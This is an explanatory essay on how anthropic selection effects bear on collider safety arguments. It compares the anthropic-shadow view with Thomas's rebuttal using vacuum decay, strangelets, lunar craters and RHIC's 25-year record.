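Distance gives no protection against vacuum decay. It spreads at the speed of light, so the first sign of it would arrive together with the destruction. If it destroyed the Moon, it would reach the Earth 1.3 seconds later. Tegmark and Bostrom noted that if a chain reaction spread more slowly than light, we would see dark spheres growing in the sky before they reached us.

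The objection applies fully to the argument from our existence, which the RHIC panel took from Hut and Rees. The argument's limit of 2×10⁻³⁶ rests on 10⁴⁷ collisions that all took place in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached us. Any of these collisions would have killed us if it had triggered vacuum decay, so in the formula s is zero by definition, and P is 1 for any value of L.

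Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, rejected the argument for this reason. They described Hut and Rees as relying on the survival of the Earth and the Moon rather than on a count across the past light cone, and called estimates on that basis "completely unreliable". For vacuum decay, they are right about both the Earth and the Moon. Their reason does not automatically apply to strangelets, which could destroy the Moon without necessarily reaching us. They also treated lunar craters as a potentially less biased record of asteroid impacts than the Earth's own, since an impact on the Moon need not harm anyone on Earth. However, not enough of the craters can be dated yet.

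Part of Hut and Rees's argument survives the objection. Kent took their result to show that a collider is far less likely to trigger vacuum decay than nature was to have done so already in our past light cone. Ćirković and colleagues accepted that natural collisions vastly outnumber artificial ones. If RHIC carried even a one-in-a-million risk, nature should already have triggered about 5×10²⁹ such disasters there. Tegmark and Bostrom reasoned that we cannot use our survival to rule this out, absurd as it sounds, so they needed a fact about us that would probably have been different if vacuum decay were common.

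### The evidence from the Earth's late formation

They used the Earth's formation date, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, most regions of space would not last that long, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier.

Suppose that disasters strike a given region at random, once every τ years on average. The region then survives for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ). For observers to exist on a planet that formed at time t_p after the Big Bang, and to be alive a further time t_o later, their region must have lasted for t_p + t_o. The chance of this is

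e^(−(t_p + t_o)/τ) = e^(−t_p/τ) × e^(−t_o/τ).

The second factor does not depend on when the planet formed, so the calculation does not require knowing how long observers take to evolve. Tegmark and Bostrom took an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time, multiplied it by e^(−t_p/τ), and rescaled the result so the probabilities summed to 1. This gave the distribution of formation dates that observers should find for their own planets.

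The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ is 10 billion years, planets that formed then have about 66% as many survivors as an equal number that formed at, say, 5 billion years. If τ is 1 billion years, they have less than 2% as many, and people on a planet that formed as late as ours would be very unusual.

Tegmark and Bostrom calculated the probability of a formation date at least as late as the Earth's for each value of τ. It falls below 5% if τ is less than 2.5 billion years, below 1% if τ is less than 1.6 billion, and below 0.1% if τ is less than 1.1 billion. They therefore concluded, with 99.9% confidence, that such disasters happen no more than about once in a billion years.

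The calculation assumes a constant rate of disasters and a particular history of planet formation, which could shift the results by an estimated 20%. The limit becomes stronger if we account for the number of places where vacuum decay could have begun and since reached us. That number grows roughly as the fourth power of time, so the chance of survival may fall as e^(−(t/τ)⁴), which lowers it more steeply for planets that form late. More fundamentally, the whole limit depends on treating the Earth as a random draw from all the planets with observers, and it uses only that one draw.

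Tegmark and Bostrom applied the result to colliders by relying on the RHIC review's finding that nature triggers any such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do. If nature triggers one at most once in 10⁹ years, accelerators trigger one at most once in 10¹² years, an annual risk of at most 10⁻¹².

The factor of 1,000 is very cautious for vacuum decay. If one disaster occurred every 1.1 billion years, about 12 should have reached our part of space since the Big Bang. Dividing 12 by the 10⁴⁷ natural collisions and multiplying by RHIC's 2×10¹¹ gives a risk of roughly 2×10⁻³⁵ over the collider's lifetime. This is another rough calculation, not theirs, based on the count for iron. It suggests that correcting for the selection effect weakens the panel's original limit only about tenfold.

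The same method cannot replace the Moon's survival as evidence about strangelets that destroy one body at a time. These strangelets can destroy a planet only after it forms, so a planet that formed late is as likely to last 4.6 billion years as one that formed early. The Earth's late formation is therefore not evidence of how common such strangelets are.

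## What the case shows about anthropic shadow

In 2010 Ćirković and colleagues extended Tegmark and Bostrom's objection from exotic physics to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and other natural catastrophes. They used "anthropic shadow" to mean the past events that we could never discover because they would have prevented us from existing. They argued that anyone who estimates a lethal risk from the Earth's history without allowing for the shadow will underestimate it. If they are right, the Moon can provide better evidence than the Earth. Thomas thinks the correction is a mistake and that the Earth's history is reliable evidence.

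### The model and its example

Ćirković had already published the basic model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). In the model, P is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given period, and Q is the chance that humans or their ancestors survive it. The example, which the 2010 paper also uses, is a supervolcanic eruption on the scale of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, with P = 0.5 per million years and Q = 0.1.

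Imagine 100 planets like ours. Over a million years, 50 have no eruption and 50 have one, and life survives on only 5 of those 50. That leaves 55 planets with observers, of which 5 have an eruption in their past. In general, the share of surviving planets that have had the catastrophe is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ),

which in this case is 1/11, or about 9%. The true chance is 50%, which is 5.5 times as high. For rarer catastrophes the gap widens towards a factor of 1/Q, here 10, and as Q approaches zero it grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that when a catastrophe is sure to wipe us out, an estimate of its probability drawn from history deserves no trust at all. Vacuum decay was their prime example.

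They claimed that the bias affects only risk estimates for hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, that are still quite uncertain, and whose frequency we estimate largely from records on Earth. They found a possible trace of it in a plot of the Earth's known impact craters by size and age, which has no very large recent craters. This is weak evidence, because very large impacts are rare by any estimate, so we should not expect to find a recent one.

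### Records kept elsewhere

The last of those conditions suggests a remedy, which is to use records that would exist whether or not we had survived. For supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, astronomers can count explosions in other galaxies like the Milky Way. For a collision with a passing black hole, they can use what they know about the stars near the Sun.

The Moon is the obvious place to look for a record of asteroid impacts, because erosion is far weaker there than on Earth. In 2010, Ćirković and colleagues saw two obstacles to using it. First, nobody could precisely date a large set of lunar craters. Counting craters by size without dating them gives only an average over billions of years, which would hide any change in the impact rate. Second, most of the big craters came from an unusually heavy bombardment about 3.8 to 4 billion years ago, so they are a poor guide to normal times.

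Dating has since improved. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Sara Mazrouei and colleagues estimated the ages of 111 lunar craters at least 10 kilometres wide and less than a billion years old. They used the heat that rocks around each crater give off at night, because large rocks slowly crumble and older craters have fewer of them. They concluded that the impact rate rose by a factor of about 2.6 some 290 million years ago. Stefan Hergarten and colleagues replied that the lunar increase might be an artefact of how the ages were calibrated.

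These craters still provide little evidence about the impacts that matter most for the shadow. An asteroid about a kilometre across or smaller can make a 10-kilometre crater, but it would not wipe out humanity. Larger asteroids are much rarer, and the Moon has only about a thirteenth of the Earth's surface area. If a 10-kilometre asteroid hits the Earth once every 100 million years, we should expect fewer than one to hit the Moon in a billion years. The Moon is therefore a much better detector of strangelets than of giant asteroids. Even if most strangelets made there would break up before stopping, its iron collisions are equivalent to about 10²² collisions at RHIC.

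### Why survival might count after all

Thomas accepts that survivors will usually find fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate implies. But he argues that long survival is evidence that the rate is low. The two effects cancel exactly, so the observed frequency needs no correction.

A small example, not his, shows how. Suppose life has survived 11 periods, one of which had an eruption, and Q is 0.1. We can compare the hypothesis that P is 1/2 with the hypothesis that P is 1/11, the observed frequency.

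| | If P = 1/2 | If P = 1/11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that life survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% |
| Chance of surviving with exactly one eruption | 0.054% | 3.9% |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, a record of one eruption fits the higher rate about four times better than the lower one. But the top row shows that life was about 280 times as likely to survive at the lower rate. Together, the two rows favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1.

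The cancellation is exact for any numbers. If life survives n periods with k eruptions, the probability of that history is proportional to

P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k.

The last factor does not contain P, so it does not affect comparisons between values of P. The rest is the formula for estimating the bias of a coin from k heads in n tosses, which is highest when P = k/n. Ćirković and colleagues derived the same expression for a series of possible disasters. With the uniform starting probabilities they assumed, their formula makes the observed frequency the most probable rate, however lethal the disasters are.

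Thomas traces the figure of 5.5 to a confusion between two questions. Someone who already knows that P is 1/2, and otherwise knows only that life has survived, should expect to find eruptions in about 1/11 of past periods. But this does not mean that someone who finds eruptions in 1/11 of past periods should conclude that P is 1/2. Thomas compares this with a common mistake about medical tests. A negative result may be strong evidence against a disease, but a patient who was very likely to have the disease before the test may still be more likely than not to have it. In the eruption case, life's survival already makes a high rate very unlikely before anyone looks at the eruption record.

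The same reasoning applies when Q is zero. Survivors are then certain to find no eruptions, so looking for eruptions gives them no further evidence. But they know that life has lasted for n periods, which would be very unlikely unless eruptions were rare. Thomas sees no important difference between this evidence and seeing a coin land tails a thousand times in a row.

Thomas makes a similar criticism of Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation from the Earth's late formation. They took it as given that observers had evolved and used only the date of the Earth's formation. Thomas also counts our region's 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay as evidence. If disasters happen on average once every τ billion years, the chance of surviving that long is e^(−13.7/τ), which is below 5% if τ is less than about 4.5. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit at the same 95% confidence was 2.5 billion years. Thomas therefore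 thinks that, in trying to avoid the bias, they threw away good evidence and got a weaker limit than the simple argument from survival gives.

### The view from Mars

The obvious objection to Thomas is that we could not have observed anything but our own survival. He answers it with an imaginary Martian, Jill, who watches the Earth from a planet with no risk of extinction. She sees life on Earth last for n generations and survive a certain number of eruptions. She would have lived to see a fatal eruption, so anthropic shadow does not affect her evidence, and she should take the observed frequency as her estimate of the risk.

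Now suppose that Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything about its history that Jill knows, and that each knows the other exists. The only relevant difference is that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill". Someone with only their shared knowledge would have to be either Jack or Jill, and Thomas argues that the two are equally likely whatever the eruption rate. Learning that he is Jack should therefore not change his estimate of that rate.

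It also doesn't matter that Jack could not have found a fatal eruption in his past, because what the evidence supports depends on everything we know, including how we got it. If a fishing net has six-inch holes, a catch of only large fish is normally no evidence about how many small fish are in the pond. But if someone who knew the pond designed the net to catch every fish in it, the large holes are good evidence that there are no small fish, even though the net could never have caught one.

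### Whether our own existence is evidence

The dispute is about whether Jack may count his own existence in this way. One rule that allows it is the self-indication assumption, which gives more weight to a hypothesis the more observers it implies. A low rate of catastrophe leaves more planets with observers, so it gets extra weight, which cancels the shadow. Thomas instead starts from the principle that, in ordinary situations, we should match our expectations to the known chances. If an eruption has a chance of 1/2, both Jack and Jill should give it a probability of 1/2 before they look at the record, however many people would exist as a result. He admits that this principle is bound to be controversial.

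The best defence of the shadow appeals to the size of the universe. Suppose there are so many planets like the Earth that some survive, and observers exist, even if catastrophes are very frequent. If we regard ourselves as a random draw from the observers on planets as old as ours, our survival is no evidence about the rate of catastrophes, because everyone in that group has survived. The eruption record is then the only evidence left about the rate, and the full correction by a factor of 5.5 applies again.

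On this view, we are like the centenarians in an example that Thomas discusses, whom a researcher has picked for their age. The fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack is no evidence for their diet. But if the researcher had picked them at random when they were young, and all had then lived to 100, that would be strong evidence for the diet. Which group is more like us?

The defence works only if we compare ourselves solely with observers at the same stage of their planet's history. If we also include observers at earlier stages, survival becomes evidence again, because frequent catastrophes would make late observers like us rarer relative to early ones. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, argues for a narrow group on the grounds that observers qualified to consider the question appeared only about 50 years ago. But it is hard to see why an estimate of volcanic risk should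 depend on who counts as qualified. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* argues that the shadow also fails under the self-sampling assumption, the main rival to the self-indication assumption. The self-sampling assumption tells us to reason as if we were a random draw from the observers who actually exist.

Turchin also tries to answer the self-indication argument without rejecting the self-indication assumption. If there are 100 safe planets and 100 dangerous ones, and only one of the dangerous ones survives, an observer is 100 times as likely to be on a safe planet. But if there are 10,000 dangerous planets and they survive at the same rate, 100 of them will have observers, and an observer is equally likely to be on either kind. There may also be no safe planets to compare with. Comets may have brought the Earth its water, and an impact cleared the way for mammals, so life like ours may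 arise only where large impacts happen.

This is a reasonable argument about asteroids, but it does not apply well to strangelets. Nobody has suggested that life depends on strangelets. And the stability of strange matter depends on the laws of physics, which are presumably the same on every planet, so safe and dangerous worlds could both exist only if there were other universes with different laws.

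Counting survival as evidence also has practical value. Suppose two pistols look alike, but one fires nine times in ten and the other one time in ten. A hundred people each pick one at random and pull the trigger at their own heads, and about 50 survive. They must now do it again. About 41 of the 50 will live if they keep the same pistol, and only about 9 if they switch. They would have no reason to keep it if their survival were not evidence about which pistol they had picked. A defender of the shadow can reply that these people existed before the first shot and could form expectations about it, whereas nobody existed to do so before life began. The Martian example is meant to answer this reply, since Jill's evidence never depended on her own survival.

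The question remains open in recent work. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that anthropic reasoning applies to anything whose selection is uncertain, not only to observers. This fits Thomas's comparison with ordinary coins. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) accepts that nobody could observe a lifeless world, but holds that this does not explain why there is a world with life. Its argument therefore needs the existence of life to count as evidence, which defenders of the shadow deny.

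Thomas's argument is stronger. The anthropic shadow arises only under a special choice of which observers to compare ourselves with, and its best-known number comes from leaving out the evidence of survival. However, his reply rests on a principle about chance that not everyone accepts, and a safety case is stronger if it does not depend on that principle.

### What the Moon adds on each view

If the shadow is real, evidence about strangelets has to come from bodies whose destruction we could have survived. The Moon qualifies only if strange matter would have consumed it slowly, or only in part. In that case we are in the same position with respect to the Moon as Jill is with respect to the Earth, and both sides should accept the lunar limit. Ćirković and colleagues would have little reason to object, since they accept that evidence from other galaxies reduces the bias in estimates of supernova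 risk.

If Thomas is right, the lunar limit is equally strong whether or not we could have outlived the Moon. The survival of the Earth and the Sun is then evidence too, and Hut and Rees's limit on vacuum decay needs no correction.

The Moon would still be useful evidence, because cosmic rays strike its bare, iron-bearing rock directly, whereas the Earth's survival is mainly evidence about collisions with light nuclei in air. That advantage has nothing to do with observers, so on Thomas's view, ignoring selection effects did not weaken the RHIC panel's argument.

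### RHIC's own record

RHIC itself offers a test of the two views, since it ran from 2000 until February 2026 and the Earth survived. The radio station WSHU (2026) put the total at over 300 trillion collisions, about 1,500 times the number of gold collisions its planners had expected. But that total includes collisions that did not involve gold. Greater Long Island's *BNL’s collider ends 25-year run, new electron-ion machine to rise* lists 10 atomic species over the machine's lifetime, and Dunlop and Fischer describe a programme of proton collisions that began in 2001. Proton collisions provide very little evidence about a danger that was supposed to come from heavy nuclei.

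Even if survival counts in full, this record is weak evidence. If RHIC made the planned 2×10¹¹ gold collisions, the absence of a disaster rules out, with 95% confidence, a risk above about 1.5×10⁻¹¹ per collision. The strongest lunar limit at the same confidence is 3×10⁻²², which is 50 billion times stricter. If all 300 trillion collisions were equally relevant, the lunar limit would still be about 30 million times stricter. A machine with a one-in-ten chance of destroying the Earth during its lifetime would leave it intact nine times out of ten, so RHIC's record favours complete safety over a risk that large by only 10 to 9.

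The two views differ only for enormous risks. On Thomas's view, our survival favours the hypothesis that RHIC was completely safe by 1,000 to 1 over the hypothesis that it was 99.9% likely to destroy the Earth. On the shadow view, survival by itself favours neither hypothesis.

But we also know that RHIC ran, not only that we survived. Suppose there was a 1% chance that a lawsuit or a breakdown would stop it from ever starting. If the machine was almost certain to be deadly, most of the surviving observers would be in worlds where it never ran. Only about 9% of them would find that it had run for its full lifetime, compared with 99% if it was safe. Even someone who takes our existence for granted should therefore favour safety by about 11 to 1.

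Turchin makes a related point about the Large Hadron Collider. In 2008 some people suggested that anthropic shadow explained its early faults, because people would survive only in worlds where the collider broke. The collider then ran for about ten years. If it had been very likely to trigger vacuum decay, he notes, most scientists should find themselves before its start or just after it. The same reasoning applies to RHIC, after 25 years of running.

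All of this assumes that a disaster would have been obvious by now. A strangelet that grew slowly enough could still be too small to notice, and in that case 25 years without a disaster would not be reassuring on either view. On the Moon, such a process would have had billions of years to become noticeable.
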